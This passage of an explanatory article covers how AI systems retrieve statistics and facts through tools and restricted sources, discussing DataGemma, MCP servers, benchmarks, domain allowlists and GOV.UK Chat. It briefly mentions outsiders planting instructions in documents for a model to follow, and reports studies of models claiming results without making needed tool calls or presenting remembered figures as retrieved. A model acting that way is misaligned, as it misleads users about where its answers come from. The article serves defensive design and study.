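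Data Commons has millions of variables, and teaching a model all their identifiers would have been too expensive. DataGemma therefore writes its requests in ordinary English. Separate software picks out the place, the statistic and any operation such as a ranking, then matches the place and statistic to identifiers. It fits the request to one of a small set of templates and sends a structured API call.

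The team built two systems this way. In retrieval-interleaved generation, the model writes an answer from memory and adds a Data Commons question beside each statistic. The user then sees the model's figure next to the official one. In the team's version of retrieval-augmented generation, a Gemma model turns the user's question into several Data Commons questions, and a larger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, answers from the tables Data Commons returns. The table shows results on 101 test questions for each system with a smaller and a larger Gemma model.

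| Result | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| **Interleaved:** statistics returned by Data Commons | 366 | 114 |
| Returned statistics that were correct | 57.7% | 58.8% |
| The model's own figures that were correct | 4.9% | 16.7% |
| **Augmented:** questions answered with Data Commons figures | 24 of 101 | 29 of 101 |
| Figures that matched the retrieved tables | 98.6% | 98.9% |
| Conclusions from those figures that were correct | 71.9% | 76.4% |

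The graders compared each number with the table the system had retrieved, so the figures near 99% show that Gemini copied numbers accurately, but not that the tables answered the question. Gemini was less reliable when it interpreted the numbers. In one case, it took a median age of 35 as evidence of a large population of young professionals and families.

More than half of the interleaved system's requests to Data Commons returned no statistic. Radhakrishnan and colleagues report that 23% to 24% of requests got a reply, but their counts imply 46% for the smaller model (366 of 793) and 28% for the larger (114 of 407). The most common reason for failure was that Data Commons did not have the data.

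Data Commons also sometimes returned the wrong statistic for the model's question, which could be worse than returning none. This happened for 26.5% of the statistics returned to the smaller model and 21.1% of those returned to the larger one, often because Data Commons lacked the exact statistic and supplied a related one.

### What replaced them

Current models write tool calls in a standard format instead of GeneGPT's arrows, and many database owners now publish tools that models can call. They often do this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting models to outside data and software. The owner runs an MCP server, a program that presents the database to the model as a list of tools.

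Google released a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server for Data Commons in September 2025 (Shah, 2025, *Introducing the Data Commons Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server*). At first, developers had to run it themselves. *Access public data insights faster* (Moscoe, 2026) introduced a version that Google hosts. The Data Commons documentation page *Query data interactively with an AI agent* lists six tools. A model can call `search_indicators` to see which statistics exist for a place, then `get_observations` to fetch the numbers. The model now chooses the exact variable, which DataGemma left to other software, but it chooses from a list of real options. The page still tells users to double-check the responses.

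Other official sources have done the same. The World Bank's Data360 server, described in *data360 mcp*, lets the model check whether a statistic covers the required country, and find its latest date, before fetching any data. The US Census Bureau has also published a server, though it does not yet cover all the bureau's data. In FedScoop's *Federal officials tap open-source standard to improve GenAI access to public data*, the bureau's AI lead, Luke Keller, calls MCP "one of many answers".

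In September 2026, the United Nations launched its own platform built on Data Commons. Mint's *UN partners with Google to launch AI-ready data platform* reports that UNICEF, the UN children's agency, had tested six models on development statistics and found an average accuracy of 21.2% across some 133,000 responses. Much of that shortfall came from missing answers. According to *The UN Turns to Google to Prepare Its Global Data for AI Agents* (Sizov, 2026), about three in five responses contained no usable number. When UNICEF repeated the questions two days later, models that gave a number on both occasions gave the same one only about half the time. The study has not been peer-reviewed, and its models, which include GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer the newest.

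Biomedical researchers have since built on GeneGPT. *Nano Bio-Agents (NBA)* (2025) found that GeneGPT's method was less accurate with smaller models, which built addresses incorrectly or failed to parse the replies. *BioTool* (2026) is a dataset of tool calls to NCBI and the protein database UniProt. Its prompt for writing answers allows general background but forbids inventing facts that should come from a record.

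### One look-up, call by call

One of the worked examples in GeneGPT's prompt looks up LMP10, an alternative name for a human gene. If a user asks which human chromosome carries the gene, the same two calls provide the answer.

| Call | Request | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Find matching records | `esearch` with `db=gene` and `term=LMP10` | Three IDs: 5699, 8138 and 19171 |
| Fetch the records | `efetch` with `db=gene` and `id=19171,5699,8138` | 19171: Psmb10, house mouse, chromosome 8 |
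| | | 5699: PSMB10, human, chromosome 16 |
| | | 8138: MECL1, human, replaced by record 5699 |

The answer is chromosome 16. A model that used the first record would answer chromosome 8, where the mouse version of the gene is. Both requests were valid, and a citation to the mouse record would support the number. But the request didn't specify a species, so the reply was to a broader question than the user's.

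Taking the top search result would have worked here because the search listed the human record first. But the second request put the mouse ID first, and the records came back in that order. A safer program adds the species to the search, checks the species field of the record it uses, and follows the note in record 8138 to the current entry. The model can then answer that human LMP10, officially PSMB10, is on chromosome 16, so the user can see which gene it looked up.

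### Five errors and how to catch them

The table lists common errors from the easiest to notice to the hardest, for someone who sees only the final answer.

| Error | Example | What the database returns | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented operation | The model calls `get_gene_location`, which NCBI does not offer | An error | Schema validation |
| Malformed parameter | The model sends `rs397784008` where NCBI expects `397784008` | An error or an empty reply | Schema validation and identifier resolution |
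| Valid call with the wrong unit, year or entity | The user means Scotland, but the request matches Scotland County in the US | A plausible figure | Echoing the interpreted request |
| Empty reply read as a negative finding | The model says a gene does not exist because one database has no record of it | An empty list | Typed error messages |
| Timeout covered by memory | The database does not respond, so the model gives a population figure it remembers | Nothing | Bounded retries, then an explicit failure |

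A schema is a machine-readable list of the permitted operations and the parameters each one takes. The harness can check every call against the schema before sending it. If the schema allows only digits in an ID, the harness will reject `rs397784008` and tell the model why. Simpler schemas also prevent some errors. In *Simple Abstractions, Dense Payloads*, Seng (2026) argues that every extra parameter gives the model another chance to choose wrongly. His company, You.com, therefore gives its research agent a search tool whose only parameter is the query.

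Schema validation does not check whether a well-formed ID refers to the right thing. Identifier resolution addresses this problem by looking up the name first and using only IDs that the database returns. An earlier version of Google's server code, available in ARJ999's copy of *Data Commons MCP Server*, includes instructions for the model never to guess an ID, to qualify place names (as in "Scotland, UK"), and to distinguish New York City from New York State.

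A call with the right IDs can still retrieve the wrong data. In the same code, the variable `TradeExports_FRA` means exports to France, and the place parameter specifies the exporting country. If the model swaps the two countries, it gets a real trade figure for the opposite direction. A request without a date returns the latest figure, so the model may answer a question about 2019 with a figure for 2024.

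The harness can help expose these errors by showing the place, statistic, unit, date and source beside the answer. It should take these details from the database's reply, because the model's description of its own request may repeat the mistake. The Data Commons reply already includes the place's name and type, the date of each value and the source. A user who sees "Scotland County, USA" beside the figure has a good chance of noticing the problem.

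Typed error messages label each kind of failure, such as "unknown identifier", "no matching record" or "service unavailable", so the model can respond to each one differently. After "no matching record", it can say only that this database has no entry under that name, not that the gene doesn't exist. AC093802.1, for example, is a real gene that had no entry under that name. The DataGemma results suggest that empty replies will be common, so developers need to plan for them.

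A timeout is hard to detect from the answer because a remembered figure looks just like a retrieved one. It is obvious in the log, where no successful call supports the figure. The harness can repeat a read-only request a few times, with a longer pause before each attempt. Repeating a malformed request is pointless because it will fail again. Once the attempts run out, the harness should report the failure to the model and require the model to tell the user. If the operator then allows an answer from memory, it should be labelled as such.

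### What function-calling benchmarks measure

Researchers first measured the errors that are easiest to notice. *Gorilla* (2023) reported that even GPT-4 often supplied inaccurate parameters or invented ways to use an API. The paper trained a smaller model, based on Meta's LLaMA, to write API calls, and paired it with a retriever that found the relevant documentation, so the model could adapt when the documentation changed. Mochi Lab's *Tool-Augmented Retrieval* reports that this model improved on GPT-4 by about 20.4% on calls to three collections of machine-learning software.

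The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) is a widely used test. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) describes one of its scoring methods, in which software parses each call into a syntax tree, a structure that separates the operation from its parameters. Differences in formatting or parameter order then don't matter, but a parameter of the wrong type still counts as an error. BFCL also tests whether a model detects that none of the available functions is relevant.

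*MAVEN* (2026) argues that this method may not fully capture whether a call makes sense in real use. In the LMP10 look-up, for example, both calls could match a reference exactly and the model could still read the wrong record in the reply.

Version 3 of BFCL included multi-turn tasks, and version 4 also tests web search and memory. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) points out that a model can score near the maximum on single calls and still fail the multi-turn tasks. An operator choosing a model for multi-step look-ups should therefore compare multi-turn scores as well as the overall average.

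### Claims that go beyond the tool results

A model can also skip a call it needed and answer as if it had made it. In *Why Didn't It Check?*, Bronder (2026) measured how often two models did this on artificial tasks. Each task gave the model a table of five candidates and asked whether the evidence established exactly one of them as the answer. The table marked one relevant entry as not supplied. Under the instructions, a missing entry meant unknown, not false, and the model could make one tool call to retrieve it.

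Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, named a candidate without enough evidence in 33 of 512 responses, or about 6%. In one case, it wrote in its reasoning that the missing entry could change the answer, but then treated the entry as false. Google's Gemma 4 made the call in all 512 of its responses and never made an unsupported claim.

Bronder then went back to the point where Qwen made each of the 33 claims and supplied different tool replies. Qwen withdrew every claim when the reply showed that the evidence did not establish the candidate, and kept every answer when the reply supported the candidate. A reply of the same length and format but with no useful information changed none of the answers, so another turn without the missing fact was not enough to make Qwen reconsider.

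These claims can be hard to find by checking whether answers are correct, because some are right by luck. In a separate test of 64 cases, 21 answers lacked support, and 11 of those were correct. Bronder's checking program found all 21 without knowing the right answers. It tried every permitted value for the missing entry, and if different values led to different answers, it treated the evidence as necessary and made the call. This corrected the ten wrong answers and supplied evidence for the 11 that were already correct.

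The study tested only two models on two kinds of artificial task, so the 6% is weak evidence of how often deployed systems make such claims. The checking program also needs a small set of permitted values and a rule that computes the answer from them, and a question about a country's population has neither. For questions like that, a harness can apply a cruder check by requiring every figure in the answer to appear in a successful tool reply or follow from one by a stated calculation.

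### Why chained calls fail more often

Many questions need several calls in a row, and a mistake in any of them can ruin the answer. If each of n calls succeeds with probability p, and the calls succeed or fail independently, the chance that all of them succeed is

P(all succeed) = pⁿ

If each call succeeds 95% of the time, a chain of five calls succeeds about 77% of the time (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.774), and a chain of ten about 60%. For a five-call chain to succeed 95% of the time, each call would need to succeed about 99% of the time.

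Real calls are rarely independent. Failures may cluster on difficult questions, in which case more chains succeed than the formula predicts. If every failure fell on the same 5% of questions, the five-call chain would still succeed 95% of the time. The formula also leaves out the chance that a model notices a bad reply and tries again.

Retries help only with failures the harness detects. Suppose each call fails 5% of the time, the harness detects every failure, and one retry has the same 95% chance of success. Each step then succeeds 99.75% of the time, and a chain of five steps succeeds about 99% of the time. If 3 of those 5 percentage points are instead silent errors, such as a record for the wrong species, the retry raises the success rate of each step only to 96.9%, and that of the chain to about 85%. Checks that expose silent errors may therefore improve a long chain more than extra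 retries do.

On multi-step questions, GeneGPT sometimes failed partway through a chain of calls. One task gave a DNA sequence and asked for other names of the gene that contained it. In 30 of the 50 questions, the model chose the right service but passed it the wrong parameters. Its average score across three multi-step tasks was 0.50, compared with 0.83 on the single-step questions, though the two sets of questions also differed in other ways.

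Shorter chains of calls are more likely to succeed. When asked for the function of the gene associated with a certain variant, GeneGPT used the gene ID in the variant's record directly, skipping the usual search for the gene. If each call succeeds 95% of the time, cutting a chain from five calls to four raises its chance of success from 77% to 81%.

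## Choosing trusted sources and enforcing the choice

An operator who connects a model to NCBI or Data Commons has already chosen the source. On the open web, the operator has to decide which sites the model may use and then restrict the system to them. Operators usually do this with an allowlist, which names the only domains or services the system may search, open or contact. A domain is the part of a web address that identifies a site, such as `who.int`.

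### Three meanings of "trusted"

"Trusted" can mean that a site's content is reliable, that outsiders can't edit the page, or that the organisation allows its data to be sent to the service. A source can be trusted in one sense but not another. The last sense matters even for simple look-ups, because every search sends a query to whoever runs the service.

| Source | Is the content reliable? | Could a stranger have written to the page? | May this service receive our data? |
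|---|---|---|---|
| Public encyclopedia | Usually, on well-known subjects | Yes, anyone can edit most articles | Only queries with nothing private in them |
| Preprint server | It varies, because papers appear before peer review | Yes, after a light check | Only queries with nothing private in them |
| Government site | Usually, on the agency's own rules and figures | Rarely, except where the site publishes outside submissions | Only what the agency needs for its own work |
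| Company file store | It varies, because old drafts sit beside current policies | Yes, if it holds outsiders' documents | Usually, within each user's permissions |

The company file store is private, but it can still contain documents written by outsiders, such as job applications and suppliers' invoices. An outsider can plant instructions in these documents for the model to follow. A single domain can also contain both official text and text written by outsiders. The US site Regulations.gov, for example, publishes official notices alongside comments from the public.

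Each of the three problems needs a different remedy. If the content is unreliable, the model needs a second source to check it against. If strangers can write to the page, the harness has to treat the text as possibly hostile. If the organisation has not cleared the service to receive its data, the model should never send it a query, however good its answers are.

### Whether the model could choose for itself

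An operator could tell the model to use reliable sources and let it judge which ones qualify, instead of keeping an allowlist. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) checks whether models follow such an instruction.

GPT-4o wrote documents about invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters. The documents imitated seven kinds of source, from Encyclopaedia Britannica and the New York Times to fan fiction and anonymous conspiracy writing. Because the subjects were invented, a model could get facts about them only from the documents. The prompt contained the documents, each labelled with its source, along with irrelevant pages and an instruction to disregard anything untrustworthy.

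In the first task, only an unreliable document contained the answer, so the model should have said it did not know. In the second, a reliable and an unreliable document contained different figures. In the third, the model wrote a summary from one document of each kind and should have left out anything found only in the unreliable one. The table shows error rates when the unreliable document was fan fiction and any reliable document imitated Britannica.

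| Task | GPT-4o | o4-mini | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline to answer from fan fiction alone | 99.8% | 96.7% | 99.8% | 71.3% |
| Choose between two conflicting figures | 24.3% | 2.3% | 2.8% | 6.7% |
| Keep fan fiction out of a summary | 29.5% | 33.5% | 48.7% | 6.7% |

The three reasoning models nearly always chose the better of two conflicting sources. But when the only source was a story, three of the four models used it almost every time. A model faces the same situation when its search returns only one page and that page is bad.

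The models could identify the better sources when asked, but did not consistently act on that judgment. Gemini wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction is creative writing and needed support from other sources. It then wrote a summary mentioning a "Climate Resilience Grant Program" that appeared only in the story.

Ahdritz and Kleiman also used 413 pairs of real news articles, each with one article from Reuters and one from an unreliable site, and inserted a conflicting detail into each pair, such as the colour of someone's shirt. GPT-4o's error rate was 28.8% and Gemini's was 24.0%, but the scoring counted "I don't know" as an error. Gemini gave that reply 22% of the time, so it seems to have repeated the wrong detail in about 2% of cases. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and no task involved more than two relevant documents.

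Newer models also favour some sites regardless of what the page contains. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 4,822 requests to find products, hotels or academic papers. Each model wrote its own queries, received up to ten results at a time, and chose which to recommend.

To separate a preference for a site from the quality of its results, the team compared results that met the same requirements. The model that judged this could not see where they came from. The team also reran each list with the order rotated, so that every result appeared once in every position. It then gave each site a rating r, with the average site at zero, and converted the rating to a score:

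preference score = (e^r − 1) / (e^r + 1 + t × e^(r/2))

Here t reflects how often a model selects both results or neither. If t is 2 and a site's rating is 0.5, the score is about 0.12, so the model selects that site's results 12 percentage points more often than an average site's. Among the four most common sites in each domain, the median score was +15 points for sites a model preferred and −18 for sites it avoided. Ten of the 12 models preferred Booking.com, and half avoided Expedia.

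These preferences could outweigh the request. The team looked at pairs in which one result met one fewer requirement than the other and the model selected only one. The median rate of selecting the worse result was 68% when it came from a preferred site and the better one came from an avoided site, and 2% when the sites were reversed. Changing the web address shown beside a product, while keeping its title and description the same, made models 19 to 65 percentage points more likely to choose it.

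Training can make a model prefer a particular source. Song and colleagues trained three small models on pairs of products in which an invented shop sold the better one 80% of the time. The models then chose that shop's product 70% to 75% of the time when both were equally good. A site's reputation can be useful evidence, but here it still influenced the choice when it no longer predicted which product was better. The study measured which results the models selected, not whether the information in them was true.

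AI search engines also draw on different sites from conventional ones. In *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) sent 55,936 queries, mostly on trending topics in the US, to six AI search engines and to Google and Bing. The AI engines cited an average of 4.3 URLs per answer, compared with 10.3 on a conventional results page. Of the domains in the study, 37% appeared only in the AI engines' citations and 38% appeared in both the citations and the conventional results. The team recorded only the first page of conventional results, so some of the domains found only in AI citations may have been on the second.

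The AI engines cited different sources from Google and Bing, but not clearly better or worse ones. Security companies flagged between 0.23% and 0.34% of the AI engines' domains as malicious, compared with 0.23% for Google and 0.42% for Bing. Most AI engines also scored between Google and Bing for credibility, and Gemini scored lowest. But Gemini's low score depends heavily on one contestable rating. Media Bias/Fact Check, which supplied the credibility ratings, gives Wikipedia a slightly negative score, and Wikipedia made up 41% of Gemini's rated citations.

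### Where to enforce the restriction

An operator can restrict a model's sources at several points between the prompt and the network. The table lists these restrictions from weakest to strongest.

| Where | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | Tells the model which sources to use | The model may not follow it |
| Site operator in the query | Adds text such as `site:who.int`, which limits that search to one domain | The model may leave it out of the next query |
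| Filter on search results | Removes other domains before the model reads the results | A separate tool may still open any page |
| List for page fetches | Checks each address before software opens it | Search results can still bring in text from other sites |
| Network rule | Blocks a machine or sandbox from contacting unlisted sites | Searches may run on someone else's servers |
| Closed collection | Lets the model search only documents the operator has chosen | The documents may be wrong, and the model still has its memory |

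Instructions are weak but worth including. In a 2025 article quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic says human testers noticed an early research system choosing pages designed to rank well in search engines over academic papers and personal blogs. Adding guidance on source quality to the prompts helped. In the shopping tests by Song and colleagues, it was easier to give models a new assumption than to remove an old one. Telling them that a product's web address had nothing to do with its price changed their choices by at most 1.3 points, while telling them that the less favoured shop was usually cheap cut their preference by 7 to 23 points.

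A site operator is more reliable if the harness adds it to every query, because the model might otherwise omit it. Filtering the results is more reliable still, because it works however the query is worded. But the fetch tool needs its own list of permitted sites, and that list must also apply to redirects, because a permitted address can forward the request to another site.

Anthropic's *Web search and web fetch* describes how these controls work together in a version of its Claude Desktop app that lets an organisation choose which company runs the model. The app checks every page fetch, including the target of each redirect, against a network allowlist. The same list applies to other programs in the sandbox, the restricted environment where the model's commands run. By default, the sandbox can reach only the service that runs the model.

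That list does not restrict web search. The provider runs the search on its own servers and returns the results over the same connection as the model's answers. Text from outside sites could therefore reach the model even if an operator blocked all of them. To prevent this, the operator has to filter the search itself, turn it off, or replace it.

One replacement is a closed collection. The app can send each query to a search server inside the organisation's network, which must reply within 15 seconds. The app uses at most ten results and shortens each extract to 600 characters. The collection is closed only if the operator also blocks page fetches and any other tools that reach outside it.

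Even then, the company that runs the model can see the queries, because the model writes them. In the app's coding sessions, the fetch tool also sends each site's domain name to an Anthropic server by default, to check it against a blocklist. An organisation can turn this check off.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's settings

OpenAI's current search tool lets developers list up to 100 permitted domains or up to 100 blocked ones. Developers write each entry without "https://", and it also covers subdomains, so permitting `nih.gov` also permits `pubmed.ncbi.nlm.nih.gov` and every other subdomain of `nih.gov`. OpenAI's older preview tool and the search models in its older programming interface do not support these filters.

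Anthropic also offers permitted and blocked lists but rejects a request that contains both. An entry can include a path, such as `example.com/blog`, which limits the search to one part of a site. This helps when a domain hosts official pages and public comments in different sections. An administrator can also restrict the domains for the whole organisation, so developers do not have to remember to. A very long list may make the request too large and cause an error.

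Subdomain rules differ between products. In the Claude Desktop network list, `*.example.com` covers `a.example.com` but not `example.com`, so an operator who wants both needs two entries. Copying a list from OpenAI's filter into that setting could block pages that OpenAI's filter allowed.

OpenAI also has a cached-only mode, which developers turn on by setting `external_web_access` to `false`. The search tool then uses stored or indexed content instead of fetching live pages. An operator who wants only certain sites still needs a domain filter. Stored pages can be out of date, and they still contain any untrusted text that was there when OpenAI saved them. The preview tool ignores the setting and uses live access, so an operator who switches to it may lose the protection without seeing an error.

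### A medical configuration

OpenAI's documentation includes a configuration for a question about how semaglutide, a diabetes drug, is used. It permits five domains:

- `pubmed.ncbi.nlm.nih.gov`, an index of biomedical papers
- `clinicaltrials.gov`, a register of medical studies
- `www.who.int`, the World Health Organization
- `www.cdc.gov`, the US public health agency
- `www.fda.gov`, the US medicines regulator

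It also blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia. This blocklist is redundant because none of the three falls within a permitted domain. In Anthropic's tool, the developer would have to remove it, since a request cannot contain both a list of permitted domains and a list of blocked ones.

The entry for the medicines regulator may be too narrow. The agency keeps its database of approved drug labels at `www.accessdata.fda.gov`, which is not a subdomain of `www.fda.gov`. If the filter applies the entry literally, the model cannot find the official label for semaglutide there. Permitting `fda.gov` would include both sites, but also every other site under that name, so the operator should check what they contain.

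The permitted sites also differ in who writes their content. PubMed lists papers from thousands of journals, and being listed there does not mean a paper's conclusions are right. The organisations running a trial write its entry on ClinicalTrials.gov, so a drug company may have written the description of its own study. For a question about dosage, the model should give the approved label more weight than either.

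The example sets `tool_choice` to `auto`, which lets the model answer without searching. Its test question includes an explicit request to search, but patients will not always include one. Setting `tool_choice` to `required` forces a search, though the model can still add claims from memory.

Finally, a setting in the configuration returns the full list of addresses the model consulted. The harness can compare each one with the five permitted domains and flag any that do not match. It needs a separate rule for OpenAI's live sports, weather and finance feeds, which appear in the list under labels such as `oai-finance`. The domain filter does not remove a patient's name from the query. Testing is needed to find out how many patients' questions these five sites can answer and what the model does with the rest.

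### ChatGPT's site-restricted queries

Reports differ on whether ChatGPT began restricting far more of its own searches to particular sites in August 2026. Promptwatch, which tracks chatbot answers, reported that the share of ChatGPT's queries containing a site operator rose from 0.37% to 16.8% on 8 August. But Dejan (2026), which collects queries through OpenAI's API, found the operator in only 20 of 14,460 queries that month, or 0.14%, and in none of the 371 queries from 8 August.

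Both companies sell marketing services to businesses that want chatbots to mention them, and the reports help advertise those services. The figures could still be accurate, and Willison considers Promptwatch's reports credible hints about changes that OpenAI does not explain. But the companies' business affects the sample, because firms like these mostly track questions about brands and products.

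The two companies also measured different things. Promptwatch collects answers from the chat interface that ordinary users see, while Dejan's August queries all came from GPT-5.5 through the API. Two days before the jump, OpenAI had announced an update to GPT-5.6 Sol for paying ChatGPT users. A change limited to that model could not have appeared in Dejan's sample.

Other counts suggest that use of the operator varies widely by model version. In Dejan's own data, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 used it in more than 5% of queries, compared with 0.15% for GPT-5.5. Peec AI, another marketing company, cites a July analysis that found the operator in about 43% of queries from GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.004% from GPT-5.5.

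Dejan puts more weight on the prompts. Over six months, 6.29% of the queries from its longer, one-off prompts used the operator, compared with 0.44% of those from its short daily prompts. It proposes running the same prompts through ChatGPT and the API on the same day. The test would also have to use the same model in both, or a difference between models could be mistaken for a difference between interfaces.

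ChatGPT's behaviour may also have changed less than the interface data suggest. Searchable, a fourth marketing company, recorded a rise from 0.2% to 18% on the same day in *ChatGPT's research depth doubled* (2026). It reads the queries from a panel in which ChatGPT shows its research, so it cannot tell whether ChatGPT began to search differently or OpenAI began to show more of what ChatGPT already did. Counting queries that contain `site:` could also understate how often ChatGPT restricts its searches. Willison believes that its search tool now takes domains as a separate parameter, which such a count would miss.

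If the change was real, it did not limit these queries to reliable sites. Search Engine Journal published the opinion that OpenAI uses them to keep out spam, and Searchable found that regulators made up a larger share of the pages ChatGPT read. But 12.2% of the restricted queries in Searchable's data went to the website of the brand Searchable was tracking. Although a company's site is a good source for its current prices, it is a poor one for judging whether its product is better than a rival's.

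ChatGPT's choice of sources changed again within a week. Searchable found that the share of answers featuring Reddit fell from 12.6% to 1.7% in about 48 hours from 14 August, though the size of the fall varied between the services that collected its data. Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026) also reported a drop, using Promptwatch's figures. Searchable suspects that ChatGPT lost access to Reddit, because its searches for Reddit fell by only 25% while the number of Reddit pages it read fell by 87%. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, which none of these counts covers.

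## How a trusted-source restriction changes the errors

Limiting a model to trusted sources prevents some errors and causes others. *How we're preventing AI misinformation at DBT* (Broome, 2026) quotes a warning from the UK's Department for Business and Trade about an error that this restriction could help prevent. Someone planning a small charity asks Google what it costs to set one up, and the AI summary above the results says £40 by post or £13 online. The department says registering a company has cost £124 by post or £100 online since 1 February 2026, and a page on GOV.UK, the government's website, lists these fees. A model that could read only GOV.UK would have been more likely to find the current fees and would have encountered fewer pages written to manipulate it.

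Restricting a model to a list of trusted sources introduces new errors, which come from gaps in the list and from what people assume about it. The permitted sources may not contain the answer, or may contain an outdated one. The model may then answer from its training data, while the user assumes that a trusted source supports every sentence. The list may also leave out evidence against an official position. Both the model and the user may accept a statement because of where it appeared, without checking whether it is correct.

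### Calculating the share of wrong answers

A short formula shows when a restriction adds more errors than it removes:

share of wrong answers = c × s + (1 − c) × (1 − a) × m

Coverage, c, is the share of questions whose answer can be found in the permitted sources, and s is the error rate when the model finds a source. When it finds none, it either abstains, at rate a, or answers from memory, and m is the share of those answers from memory that are wrong.

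The figures in this table are invented.

| System | c | s | a | m | Wrong | Unanswered | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open web | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 13.4% | 1.0% | 85.6% |
| Restricted, rarely abstains | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 14.8% | 6.0% | 79.2% |
| Restricted, usually abstains | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 5.8% | 24.0% | 70.2% |

In this example, the restriction cuts the error rate on sourced answers from 12% to 4% but raises the total share of wrong answers, because the listed sources don't answer 30% of the questions and the model guesses at most of those. Raising the abstention rate to 0.8 removes most of these guesses. On the open web, the same change would only reduce wrong answers from 13.4% to 11.9%, because the model seldom lacks a source there.

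With these figures, the restriction reduces errors only if the model abstains. If both systems abstain at the same rate, that rate has to exceed about 31%. The threshold depends on how often the model's remembered answers are wrong. If fewer than about 34% of them were wrong, the restriction would reduce errors even if the model never abstained.

Abstaining also reduces the number of right answers, because half of the model's guesses would have been correct. If a right answer earns one point and no answer earns zero, the cautious restricted system scores higher than the open one only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about two points. A penalty that large is easier to justify for drug doses than for bus timetables.

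The formula treats every answer as either right or wrong and every error as equally serious. It also assumes that the model finds the answer whenever a permitted source contains it, and never abstains after finding it. In practice, a search that misses the answer often returns related pages, and the model may base a wrong answer on those instead of on memory.

The rates can also affect each other. The questions that an official site leaves out may be unusual ones, which the model answers from memory less accurately than average. A restriction may also change the abstention rate. Xie and colleagues found that models abstain more readily when the retrieved text indicates that no answer exists, but official sites seldom list the questions they do not answer.

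### Falling back on memory

General-purpose models seem to abstain too rarely for a restriction to work on its own. In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) built a set of 22,066 questions and answers about UK public services. They collected 2,781 pages from GOV.UK and had Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 model write questions about each page as different imagined people, in the style of real posts on forums such as Reddit. The 11 models they tested rarely abstained, gave long answers and varied widely in accuracy.

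Some of the wrong answers would have caused problems for people who followed them. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 8B produced the false claim that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order. An open model from OpenAI gave the wrong conditions for Guardian's Allowance, a benefit for people raising a child whose parents have died. The long answers made matters worse by burying important facts and going beyond what the government's own pages say.

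Users often cannot tell whether an answer came from memory. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison of AI search engines, 82% of Grok's answers and 38% of Gemini's cited no website. The engines may have relied on what they learned in training or read pages without showing them. An answer without citations gives the reader a reason to be careful, but in a restricted system, a remembered claim can appear beside a sentence with an official link and look equally well supported.

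In the simplest case, the search returns nothing, and the harness can send a fixed reply instead of letting the model guess. This check does not catch searches that return related but unhelpful pages. For those, the harness needs to compare each statement with the retrieved text and remove or label any statement that no passage supports.

### What the medical experiments compare

A direct test of a restriction would run the same model on the same questions, once with open search and once with a list of permitted sites, and count the right, wrong and missing answers. Few such comparisons exist. The available studies in medicine and public services each lack part of this design, so the formula's rates for real systems remain largely unknown.

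In medicine, *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (2026) comes closest to testing a trusted-source restriction. It checks medical claims against three kinds of evidence: a fixed collection drawn from PubMed, textbooks and the clinical reference StatPearls; articles indexed by Google Scholar; and Google results filtered for authoritative domains such as .edu, .gov and .org. It then labels each claim as supported, refuted, ambiguous or without evidence.

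This design can show which collection has evidence on a claim. But it starts from existing claims, so it does not measure how often a model limited to one collection would mislead a patient or decline to answer. Its widest search was also filtered, though only loosely, since anyone can register a .org address.

Several other studies compare retrieval from a medical collection with no retrieval, and find that the collection helps surprisingly little. In *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, Buskila (2026) tested two small Google models, the general Gemma 3 4B and the medically trained MedGemma 4B. Each answered 1,273 four-option questions from a US medical licensing test, with and without passages from a collection of explanations of other medical exam questions. Buskila ran every question three times and took the majority answer.

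MedGemma scored 53.3%, 6.8 points higher than Gemma. Adding the passages did not improve either model's score by a statistically significant amount. MedGemma's score fell by 1.9 points, but that could easily be chance (p = 0.16). The result may reflect poor coverage as much as poor use of the passages, because explanations written for one exam may not contain the answers to another.

*When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (2026) tested more combinations, pairing five open models of 7 billion to 72 billion weights with four retrievers and four collections, and found only modest gains. It also points out that a model can read a document, ignore it and answer correctly from memory, so a correct answer next to a good source is weak evidence that the source helped. Larger models need the help even less. In *Effects of Cross-lingual Evidence in Multilingual Medical Question Answering* (2026), models with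 more than 70 billion weights did very well on English medical questions without any added evidence.

These results apply best to settled knowledge, which appears many times in a large model's training data. They are a poor guide to questions about this year's vaccine schedule or a drug approved last month. Multiple-choice tests also give no credit for abstaining, so they cannot measure the main benefit a restriction might have.

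### GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat, a public assistant built by the UK government, answers questions about tax, benefits, visas and other services using only one trusted source, the guidance on GOV.UK. The Government Digital Service, which runs the site, added the assistant to the GOV.UK app in May 2026. *GOV.UK Chat launches* (Government Digital Service, 2026) presents it as an alternative to searching 80,000 pages of guidance.

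The Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reports that nearly 70% of the 157 people surveyed found an early prototype, which used OpenAI's GPT-3.5, useful, but its answers fell short of the accuracy required for the site. In a few cases it presented invented information as fact, mostly after an ambiguous or inappropriate question. Matthew Gregory, the site's lead data scientist, explained in a comment that the team had used prompting to make the model rely "mainly" on the retrieved pages. The model could therefore read only trusted pages, but its answers could still include information that wasn't in them.

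The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes several more controls in the current version, which runs on Anthropic's Claude models. Before any search, software filters the pages to favour authoritative, current guidance and removes any that contain personal information. It divides long pages into sections and keeps the headings, so that a paragraph about one group of people does not lose its context.

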